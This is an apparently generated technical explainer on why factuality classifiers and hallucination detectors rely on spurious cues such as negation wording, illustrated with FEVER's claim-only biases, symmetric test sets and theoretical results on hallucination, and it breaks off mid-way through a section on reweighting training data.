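# Why factuality classifiers rely on spurious cues, and whether retrieval or agentic search fixes this

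## How factuality classifiers work and what a spurious cue is

A factuality classifier is a model trained on examples labelled true or false to score new text for truth. Developers use these classifiers to check the output of large language models, which often produce fluent falsehoods, or hallucinations. A classifier can classify a text correctly by using facts that establish whether it is true, or by using features of the writing that happened to go with one label in the training data. Researchers have tried to tell which of these a classifier is doing, and whether search results make it rely more on the facts and less on the writing.

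In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and the answers are good examples of the errors a factuality classifier has to catch. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and said he completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and said Harvard, 2005, and Llama gave a third title and said MIT, 2007. None of the models searched the web, and none gave the right title or the right year, 2001.

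To catch the error in ChatGPT's answer, a checker that sees only that answer needs the real title or year, either from its own training or from a source such as a library catalogue. Grammar and plausibility don't help, because the answer is grammatical, the title suits a machine learning researcher, and the year is off by one. A checker that sees all three answers could at least detect that they disagree. A checker with only one answer and neither the real title nor the real year will still output a score, but it has to base that score on something else.

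### From labelled texts to a verdict

Building a classifier starts with a collection of labeled texts. A pretrained language model, called the backbone, turns each text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. A much smaller network on top of the backbone, called the head, turns the hidden states into an output. A classification head outputs a probability for each label, and a regression head outputs one number on a continuous scale. Huang, Yang and Arase (2026), in *DiVA*, call any verifier of this kind "discriminative", and "discriminative verifier" is the most common alternative name for a factuality classifier.

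The head can be very small. One detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection, takes the hidden state of an answer's last token (a word or piece of a word) and the average hidden state over the whole answer. It joins the two and passes them through four layers, with hidden layers at most 256 units wide, to produce a probability that the answer is a hallucination.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write out the common choice, binary cross-entropy. If $r$ is the score between 0 and 1 that the classifier gives an answer, the loss is

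$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}[\log r]\; -\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{incorrect}}[\log(1-r)].$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the answer is correct and about 2.30 if it is incorrect. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss stops falling. The formula contains only scores and labels, so any feature of the text that pushes scores toward the right labels lowers the loss, even if it is unrelated to the facts.

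A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024), a small model for checking claims against documents, uses 0.5. Moving the threshold to catch more errors also produces more false alarms, so some developers let the user set it.

A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning and then states a verdict in words. Zhang and colleagues trained one to end with "Yes" or "No" and scored each solution by the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 sampled chains of reasoning. In one of their examples, a solution to a word problem overlooks the word "each" and prices two streaming services as if they were one. The discriminative verifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier gave it 0.0015. This is a single selected example, and it favors the generative verifier because the problem contains everything needed to find the mistake.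 Written reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored, such as the year of a dissertation.

Despite examples like that, people still use classifiers, mostly because they need less computation. A classifier needs one pass over the text, while a generative verifier has to write its reasoning token by token. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that, on competition mathematics, a generative verifier used nearly 76 times as much computation as the paper's classifier to check the same 32 solutions. Much of that gap comes from model size, since the generative verifier had 32 billion parameters and the classifier 1.5 billion. *MiniCheck* reports accuracy on a par with GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost, again with a far smaller model. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026)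 adds that language models acting as judges can favour their own output and give results that are hard to reproduce.

The other traditional argument for classifiers is that they give continuous scores, while a language model that grades answers from 1 to 5 produces many ties, which make the answers hard to rank. This argument has weakened, because a generative verifier can also give fine-grained scores if its user has access to the probabilities it assigns to the grades. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a simple method that averages the five grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. In 100 repeated comparisons of one correct and one incorrect attempt at a task, this removed every tie and put the correct attempt ahead 69 times. With 20 grades, the correct attempt came out ahead 77 times.

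### True, or supported by a document

A classifier's labels determine what it learns, and in this literature they can mark either whether an answer is factual or whether it is supported. An answer is factual if it agrees with the world, and supported (also called "faithful" or "grounded") if a particular document backs it up. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both criteria in terms of an answer's individual claims. Under the support rule, an answer is a hallucination if any of its claims lacks support in the reference. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if some specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false.

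Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is just "Paris".

| Answer | Support rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | acceptable | acceptable |
| Paris, which is known for the Eiffel Tower | hallucination | acceptable |
| Paris, which lies on the Rhine | hallucination | hallucination |
| Lyon | hallucination | hallucination |

The Eiffel Tower answer comes from *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which classes it as hallucinated but factual. The rules disagree only on that row, but the disagreement matters a good deal in practice because language models add true details very often. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with automatic ones. With a prompt that described the support rule, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of 300 answers by one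 model and missed one real error. With a prompt that described the factual rule, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. On the same answers, Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags fell only from 27 to 17, and the experiments do not explain why the two models differ. They do show that the added details cause many of the wrong flags under the support prompt, since removing those details lowered the false positive rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

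The two notions can also come apart the other way. A claim copied faithfully from a mistaken web page is supported and false.

Many "hallucination detectors" test only whether a source supports a claim. *MiniCheck*, for example, takes a document and a claim and outputs "supported" or "unsupported". *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) points out that HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, also labels answers against a provided source. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for using "factuality" to mean agreement with the world and "hallucination" to mean conflict with the model's input or training data, but the terms are still used loosely. Bespoke Labs' *Hallucinations, Fact checking, Entailment and all that. What does it all mean?* defines "grounded factuality" as agreement with a supplied document, then illustrates it with the claim that Athens was the capital of Greece in 1828. That claim is false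 whatever the document says, because the capital that year was Nafplio.

A good result on a support benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector could have caught the dissertation answer, because there was no document to compare that answer with.

### Where the missing fact can come from

One possible source is parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in a model's weights during training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which a model can judge without looking anything up. In *HalluciNot*, Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025) built a classifier with one part that checks whether a document supports a claim and another that checks whether the claim is common knowledge. For the common-knowledge part, they froze the backbone, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and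 trained only a head on top, because they wanted to use the knowledge from pretraining. This design is sensible for facts that appear all over the web, but risky for obscure ones such as the title of one person's dissertation.

The alternative is to use evidence, which is text from outside the model that bears on whether a claim is true. Gold evidence is the set of passages that human annotators have marked as settling a claim. Researchers use it to test how well a system does when the search has already succeeded. The judge is the component that takes in the claim and the evidence and gives a verdict, and it can be a classifier or a generative verifier. Besides true and false, many judges can return "not enough information" (NEI) when the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim.

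One-shot retrieval searches for evidence once, using the claim itself as the query. For the dissertation, the query would be ChatGPT's sentence, including the false title, and the results could easily be pages about boosting. Agentic search is a loop in which a model writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. An agent might look up Kalai's publication list, find the real title there and then search for its year. This can take longer, because an agent may repeat retrieval many times, and ordinary retrieval takes hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, according to *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*.

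### Spurious cues and how to test for them

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the statement true or false. Common examples are negation, length and formatting. If the false statements in a training set contain "not" more often than the true ones, a classifier will lower its loss by rating statements with "not" as less likely to be true. Huang and colleagues assert that classifiers without external knowledge often depend on such cues.

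Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Relying on a spurious cue is one way a classifier can end up with such a rule. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use the related term "spurious correlation" for a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks should not matter, and they acknowledge that this is a judgement about the task. A claim's topic illustrates why. A classifier that gives low scores to every claim about obscure people may be right more often than not, since language models do make more mistakes about them, but obscurity does not make any particular claim false.

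The oldest test for cues is to withhold the information a model is supposed to need. A claim-only baseline, for example, is a classifier that is given the claim without the evidence. The idea comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on hypotheses alone. If the label depends on both sentences, such a model should do no better than always choosing the most common label. On one large dataset, SNLI, the model scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On four of the ten datasets it showed no improvement, so the problem is not universal.

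A high claim-only score is ambiguous, however, because the model may be using either statistical quirks of the dataset or background knowledge about the world, as Poliak and colleagues note. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that its language models beat chance on claims alone, and treats this as a measure of parametric knowledge. That interpretation is safer for a model that never trained on the benchmark, since it had no chance to learn the benchmark's quirks. For a trained classifier, the two explanations have to be separated. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, did this by training a second version with random word vectors in place of pretrained ones, which removes most of the world knowledge and leaves the quirks.

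The claim-only baseline measures how well the wording of claims in a dataset predicts their labels, but it cannot show that a classifier that also receives evidence relies on the same cues.

For that, one needs a counterfactual test: change one feature, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the verdict changes. Veitch and colleagues put the requirement formally. Let $Z$ be the feature that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

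$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$ (strictly, with exceptions of probability zero). Turn a true answer into a bulleted list, and the score should stay put. The test also has to run in the other direction. Keep the wording and change the fact, say by replacing 2001 with 2002, and the score should move. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for everything passes the formatting test perfectly, which is why the first direction alone proves little.

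It is hard to change a cue without also changing whether the statement is true. Deleting "not", for example, removes the cue but also reverses the meaning. To vary negation alone, a tester needs pairs like "the shop is closed" and "the shop is not open", which are tedious to write in bulk. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a weaker check that works on ordinary data. When the label shapes the text, an invariant classifier must give the same distribution of scores to, for instance, long and short statements that share a label. A classifier can pass this check without being invariant, and other causal structures require a different check.

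### Scoring a detector

Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the positives are false answers, and a detector scores three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true answers 0.6 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a true answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

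AUROC does not depend on the threshold. With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector classifies three of the five answers correctly. Halving all the scores makes it flag nothing, so it gets only two right, but the AUROC is still 0.83 because the order has not changed. Some developers train directly for ranking. Montgomery and colleagues, for example, use a loss that compares every correct answer in a batch with every incorrect one, the same pairs that AUROC counts.

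AUROC also doesn't depend on the reason for the ranking. If false answers in a test set tend to be longer, a detector that counts words will get a fairly high AUROC.

That leaves three questions about any factuality classifier, each needing its own experiment. The first is whether it uses spurious cues. A claim-only baseline shows whether a dataset contains any, and a counterfactual test shows whether a given classifier responds to them. The second is whether evidence raises the classifier's accuracy, which requires comparing the same classifier with and without evidence on the same claims. The third is whether its verdict depends on content. A classifier can gain accuracy from search results and still change its verdict when someone reformats the claim, so testing this requires changing the facts in the claim or the evidence, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the verdict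 changes accordingly.

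## What a classifier learns when the facts are missing from its input

A classifier with no information about when Adam Kalai finished his dissertation still has to score the claim that he finished it in 2002. Training pushes that score toward the share of true statements among the training statements that the classifier cannot tell apart from this one.

To see why, take a group of statements that look alike to the classifier, so that it has to give them all the same score $r$. If a fraction $p$ of them are true, the average cross-entropy loss on the group is

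$$-p\log r-(1-p)\log(1-r).$$

The derivative is zero at $r=p$, which is the minimum, so the best score is the probability that the statement is true given the information available to the classifier. When that information includes the fact, the probability is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it depends on other features of the input, such as wording, length or topic.

If half the statements are true and nothing in the input correlates with the label, the classifier can do no better than to score every statement 0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.69. If instead 80% of confidently phrased statements are true and 80% of hesitantly phrased ones are false, scoring the confident statements 0.8 and the hesitant ones 0.2 lowers the loss to 0.50.

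*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) proves the same result for a model that sees only a spurious feature, coded as +1 or −1, which agrees with the label a fraction $\lambda$ of the time. The model minimizes its loss by outputting $\log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$ times the feature. At $\lambda=0.8$, that output converts to a probability of 0.8 for the positive label when the feature is +1, and 0.2 when it is −1.

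A classifier that is certain of a fact gains nothing from a cue, but one that only half-remembers the fact can still benefit. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) derives the optimal classifier for combining an informative but imperfect signal with a factor that does not cause the label. That classifier uses the factor whenever its link to the label differs from chance.

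Training can produce a classifier that is worse than the optimal one. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data in which a complex feature determined the label and a simpler, spurious feature only correlated with it. The spurious feature slowed the learning of the complex one. By their analysis, once a network has learned the spurious feature, the gradient toward the real one is multiplied by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. This factor is 0.64 at 80% agreement and 0.19 at 95%. The networks also kept the spurious feature after they had fully learned the real one. However, pretrained image models in the same paper were much more robust to spurious features than models trained from scratch, and factuality classifiers usually start from a pretrained model.

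Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B to label answers to quiz and exam questions as correct or incorrect. On questions about things the model already knew, half the training answers were correct. On unfamiliar questions, the answers were all correct in one version of the training set and all incorrect in the other. As test questions became more unfamiliar, the classifier trained on the first version shifted toward "correct" and the one trained on the second shifted toward "incorrect", regardless of the answer being judged.

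Kang and colleagues call this default an intelligent "blind guess". The classifier only has to detect that a question is unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity itself works as a cue. Their training sets were deliberately extreme, so the experiment establishes the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is on ordinary data. If the classifier's input also includes wording, it can lower its loss further on unfamiliar questions by making one guess for confident phrasing and another for hesitant phrasing.

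### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all claims are true. A classifier knows the facts behind 40% of them and judges those correctly. For the other 60% it follows a cue that agreed with the label 80% of the time in training. On new data of the same kind, its accuracy is

$$0.4+0.6\times 0.8=0.88.$$

If the cue becomes uninformative, 0.5 replaces 0.8 and accuracy falls to 70%. If the cue now agrees with the label only 20% of the time, accuracy falls to 52%, although the classifier has stored just as many facts as before.

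If we add a search that settles 70% of the unknown claims, the classifier judges 82% of all claims on the facts and the remaining 18% on the cue.

| | Cue agrees 80% of the time | Cue agrees 50% | Cue agrees 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 88% | 70% | 52% |
| With search | 96.4% | 91% | 85.6% |

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Developers usually test on a held-out part of the data they collected for training, so the cue works equally well on both, and they see only the left-hand column. If they assumed that the classifier guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned a fact, they would conclude from its 88% accuracy that it had learned 76% of the facts, almost twice the real figure. The same test also understates the benefit of search, which adds 8.4 points in the left-hand column and 33.6 in the right-hand one. Developers can detect the problem by comparing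 accuracy on test sets that differ in the cue. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) makes this comparison for real truthfulness classifiers, using one set of naturally written answers and another whose surface features are flipped.

The classifier also still relies on the cue when search fails to settle a claim. Search shrinks the accuracy gap between the best and worst columns from 36 points to 10.8, but only because it leaves the classifier fewer claims to guess. On the 18% of claims that search doesn't settle, accuracy is still 80%, 50% or 20%, depending entirely on the cue.

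The example makes three assumptions that favor search: the classifier drops the cue as soon as evidence arrives, it never misreads the evidence, and search is equally likely to fail on every kind of claim. If the last assumption is false, search may not improve accuracy at all. Of every 100 claims in the left-hand column, 60 are unknown, and the classifier, by relying on the cue, gets 48 of those right and 12 wrong. If the 42 claims that search settles are all among the 48 that the classifier already got right, accuracy stays at 88%.

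The judge could avoid relying on the cue if it were allowed to return "not enough information". It could then answer 82% of the claims, all correctly, and abstain on the rest, even if the cue changed. But the scoring has to give it an incentive to abstain. Kalai and colleagues show that if a correct answer earns one point and both errors and abstentions earn nothing, abstaining is never the best policy, and they note that this also holds for models with search.

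They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. They meant this for language model benchmarks, but the arithmetic also works for a verifier. With $t=0.9$ an error loses nine points, so guessing from an 80% cue scores $0.8-0.2\times 9=-1$ on average, and abstaining is better because it scores zero. With $t=0.75$ an error loses three points and the guess scores 0.2 on average, so guessing is still better than abstaining. A penalty also doesn't help much after the cue's reliability changes, because the classifier will still treat it as 80% reliable.

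### Facts that no pattern predicts

The 60% share of unknown facts in the example was arbitrary, and a larger model trained on more text would know more. But Kalai and colleagues' theory gives a reason to doubt that the unknown share would fall to zero for one large class of facts.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* begins with a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Plausible statements are divided into a valid set $\mathcal V$ and an error set $\mathcal E$. Half the examples are valid statements from the language model's training distribution, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal E$. A classifier can learn to recognize misspelled greetings it has never seen, because some kinds of error follow a pattern. But birthdays have no such pattern, so a classifier can't learn whether a stranger was born on August 29 from other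 people's birthdays, however many it sees.

A language model can serve as a classifier for this task: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the resulting misclassification rate, and $\mathrm{err}$ the rate at which the model generates errors when it writes text itself. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta .$$

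The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's own text falls above the probability threshold and how often real text does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ordinary pretraining keeps it small. The ratio $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is also small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. When both are small, a model that cannot separate valid statements from errors will generate errors.

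The arbitrary-facts model is a formal version of the birthday case. Each prompt has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen uniformly at random, independently of every other prompt. Each training example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". The smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has is $m$, and the largest is $M$. The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of prompts that appear with the correct answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$.

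The theorem says that any algorithm that takes $N$ training samples and outputs a language model satisfies, with probability at least 99% over the correct answers and the training examples,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}.$$

It adds that an efficient algorithm exists that outputs a calibrated model ($\delta=0$) which, again with probability at least 99%, satisfies

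$$\mathrm{err}\;\le\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{\mathrm{sr}}{M+1}+\frac{13}{\sqrt N}.$$

With enough data, then, the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can reach. For example, if the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on its error rate is about 18% with 100 million training examples. With 10,000 examples, the last term of that bound alone is about 0.9, so the bound is uninformative.

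Facts the model saw only once matter because they can be used to estimate how many it never saw. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of the next ones will be new. This is the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. Kalai and Vempala (2024) first used it this way in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, with examples like who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, and where.

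Kalai and colleagues prove their result for errors in generation, so applying it to a separately trained factuality classifier is an inference. The inference is fairly short, because one step of their proof is about classification. If a prompt never appeared in training, the training data contain no information about its correct answer, so we can treat that answer as if it were drawn at random after training ended. The classifier's labels for the possible answers are already fixed by then, so its expected error rate on an equal mix of right and wrong answers is exactly one half. The argument assumes only that the language model learned from the training data, so it should hold for any classifier that has no other source for the fact.

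In the Is-It-Valid task, the right and wrong answers to an arbitrary question come from the same list and have the same form, so a classifier that doesn't know the fact has no cue to use and can do no better than chance. Real training sets are built differently. The true statements may come from an encyclopedia and the false ones from a language model or from annotators asked to make something up, and the two kinds of text can differ in ways unrelated to the facts. If a classifier without evidence scores well above 50% on arbitrary facts it has never seen, the extra accuracy has to come from such differences.

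The theory covers only some facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. They say the same about references to publications, since even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV and in several indexes. Dissertation titles are probably similar, in which case the chatbots' wrong answers about Kalai's dissertation are better explained by something else, such as limited capacity to store their training data. Kalai and Vempala add that this justifies letting a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built only from its own training data. The same reasoning favors giving a classifier search, since some of the facts it lacks appear in its backbone's training data.

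### What labelled false statements add

A factuality classifier trains on statements labelled false as well as true ones, whereas a language model's pretraining text is, in the idealized theory, all true. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask how much the statements labelled false help.

The model is a game between a detector and an opponent. The opponent picks a set $K$, which represents the true statements, from a list of candidate sets that the detector knows. It then reveals the members of $K$ one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but every member must eventually appear. A second set $G$ stands for everything a language model might output. At each step, the detector can check whether particular statements belong to $G$ and to the candidate sets, and must then say whether $G$ contains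 anything outside $K$. It succeeds "in the limit" if its answer is correct from some finite step onward.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible from true examples alone exactly when the detector could also work out which candidate set is $K$. Working out the set is called language identification, a problem that goes back to work by E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980. It is usually impossible. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the regular languages, a relatively simple class, cannot be identified this way.

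True examples can never rule out the possibility that more statements are true. Suppose statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, $G$ contains all of them, and $K$ might be any finite set of numbers or all of them. The opponent reveals 1 and keeps repeating it. $K$ might contain only 1, in which case $G$ hallucinates, so the detector must eventually flag $G$ as hallucinating. The opponent then reveals 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector flags $G$ again, then moves on to 3. If this continues forever, every number appears, so $K$ contains all of them, $G$ never hallucinated, and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

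(The paper's own illustration, in which each candidate set contains the multiples of one number, is a poor one. Karbasi and colleagues say that no detector exists for it, but guessing the smallest number revealed so far soon identifies $K$. The theorem doesn't depend on the illustration.)

The result reverses when the detector also sees labelled false statements. The opponent must now go through every possible statement and label it true or false. A detector then exists for every countable list of candidate sets. At each step, it checks whether $G$ contains any statement labelled "false" so far. If so, it reports a hallucination, and otherwise it reports none. This works because any false statement in $G$ will eventually appear with its label.

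Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with expert feedback. It supports the need for false examples, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector trained on a finite number of them will be reliable. The number of steps before the detector settles depends on $K$, on $G$ and on the order of the examples, and the detector has no way to determine when it has settled. For any training set size $n$, the opponent can hold back the first false statement in $G$ until position $n+1$, so after $n$ examples the detector will wrongly report no hallucinations. The paper leaves open how many false examples reliable detection needs. For the related task of generating new valid statements, *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* gives bounds that are doubly exponential for regular languages and that no algorithm can compute for context-free languages.

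The detector in the proof also gives a single verdict on everything a model might ever say, not one on each answer, and it never generalizes. It looks up statements that somebody has already labelled, whereas a factuality classifier is useful only for statements that nobody has labelled. If the lookup table has not yet reached "Kalai finished in 2002", it provides no information about that statement. A trained classifier that has never seen the statement will still produce a score, based on whatever separated the true examples from the false ones in its finite training set.

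A few hundred incorrect examples can improve accuracy substantially. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of the language model Mistral 7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on incorrect answers. For each question, they then chose the option for which the first copy's log-likelihood exceeded the second's by the most. Accuracy was 60% for the original model, 66% after training on correct answers alone, and 81% with both copies. Increasing the number of incorrect answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points.

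Hamdan and Yuret argue that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't contain much information about the different questions in the test, so the model must already have stored the answers, and training helped it use them. If they are right, false examples help a model use the facts it has stored but don't add missing ones, so they would not reduce the unknown 60% in the worked example.

Another possible explanation for their result is that the second copy learned what the wrong options on this test tend to look like. Wrong answers borrowed from an unrelated test could not teach it that, and training with them raised accuracy only to about 70%. Up to 11 of the 15 points gained over training on correct answers alone could therefore come from recognizing the style of the test's wrong options. The borrowed answers were also less plausible, and Hamdan and Yuret attribute the difference to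 that. Scoring the options without the questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

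## FEVER: verdicts predicted from the claim alone

FEVER, the dataset that established this problem in fact checking, contains 185,445 short claims to be checked against Wikipedia. To build it, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave annotators sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and asked them to write claims that each stated a single fact. The annotators then altered each claim in up to six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, making it more specific or more general, or replacing part of it with something similar or dissimilar. In the guidelines, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Obama has never been to the UK before" when negated, and "Barack Obama visited France" when part of it is replaced with something similar.

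In a second round, annotators labelled each claim supported, refuted or "not enough information" without knowing which sentence it came from. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the gold evidence.

Many of FEVER's false claims therefore began as true ones that annotators deliberately altered, and the quickest way to make a true sentence false is to negate it. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not". To discourage this, Thorne and colleagues provided more examples and an interface that highlighted any altered claim containing "not". This may have pushed some annotators toward other negative phrases, since "failed to", "refused to" and "unable to" were all strongly associated with refuted claims, though "did not" still ranked first.

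### What the wording gives away

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict FEVER's labels from the claims alone. It reached 61.7% on a development set where each of the three labels makes up a third of the claims. The original FEVER baseline, which used evidence it retrieved from Wikipedia, scored 52.1%. Much of the baseline's error came from its search, since it scored 80.8% when given the gold evidence. But even NSMN, a leading system at the time, scored 69.7% with evidence, only eight points more than BERT without any.

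Some of BERT's 61.7% could come from knowledge, since its pretraining text included Wikipedia. To check for this effect, Schuster and colleagues compared pretrained and random word vectors in a simpler model, which scored 57.3% with pretrained vectors and 54.1% with random ones. Knowledge stored in the word vectors therefore added about three points, and the model was still 21 points above chance without it.

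To find the phrases responsible, they scored each two-word phrase $w$ and label $l$ by local mutual information:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}.$$

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. The factor $p(w,l)$ keeps rare phrases from dominating, since a phrase that occurs once always predicts its label perfectly. These are some of the highest-ranked phrases, with the share of their occurrences that had the given label. ("Least one" is a fragment of "at least one".)

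| Label | Phrase | Training set | Development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | did not | 83% | 90% |
| Refuted | refused to | 87% | 97% |
| Refuted | failed to | 88% | 96% |
| Supported | least one | 90% | 77% |
| Supported | american actor | 79% | 45% |
| Not enough information | award winning | 52% | 79% |
| Not enough information | finished college | 68% | 42% |

Only about 20% of the training claims are refuted, so a claim containing "did not" is roughly four times as likely to be refuted as the average claim. The cues for the other two labels are weaker and carry over less reliably to the development set. For example, 55% of the training claims are supported, so "american actor" adds much less information than "did not". Schuster and colleagues estimate that give-away phrases could affect 34% of refuted claims, 33% of supported claims and 16% of claims without enough information.

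RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, was not much better than BERT at predicting verdicts from the claim alone. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) compared RoBERTa with and without the evidence.

| Dataset | Claim alone | Claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER, supported or refuted only | 79.1% | 92.2% |
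| MultiFC | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| Liar-Plus | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| Liar-Plus, true or false only | 72.6% | 70.5% |

Evidence clearly raises accuracy on FEVER, but the 27-point gain with three labels probably overstates how well the model compares claims with evidence. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no gold evidence, so Thorne and Vlachos paired them with random sentences from the closest Wikipedia page. A model can learn to recognize a sentence that has little to do with the claim, which is easier than deciding whether a relevant sentence supports it. Without those claims, the gain is 13 points, and a model that sees only the claim gets nearly four in five verdicts right.

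### The symmetric test set

To find out whether models that receive evidence actually use it, Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which the claim gives no information about the label. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence that stated the opposite facts but stood in the same relation to each other. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs, paraphrased here:

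| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | refuted |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | supported |

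Every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a classifier that reads only the claim gets exactly half of the claim-evidence pairs right. A classifier that reads only the evidence also gets exactly half right. The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original pairs. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

NSMN fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs. ESIM, an older kind of neural network, fell from 80.8% to 55.9%, and BERT from 86.2% to 58.3%. All three were given evidence during training and testing, but they had learned to produce the right verdicts on FEVER largely without comparing the claim with the evidence.

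Schuster and colleagues attribute the fall to the biased phrases, but the test can't distinguish reliance on those phrases from reliance on stored knowledge. Because half the evidence in the set is invented, a model that uses stored facts about Johnson's career instead of the sentence about the Giants makes the same mistakes as a model that relies on "did not". In both cases the verdict doesn't follow the evidence, and the test is meant to detect that failure.

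The drop in accuracy also depends on the model and the setup. On a larger release of the symmetric data, Thorne and Vlachos measured 74.8% for BERT and 78.3% for RoBERTa after ordinary training on FEVER. Both are well above 58% but still 10 to 12 points below the same models' accuracy on FEVER.

### Changing the training data

The first remedy was to reweight the training examples. Each example $i$ gets an extra weight $\alpha^{(i)}\ge 0$, so that its loss counts $1+\alpha^{(i)}$ times. For a phrase $j$ and a label $c$, let $b_j^c$ be the weighted share of claims containing the phrase that have that label. The method chooses the weights before training by minimizing

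$$\sum_j \max_c b_j^c+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2 .$$

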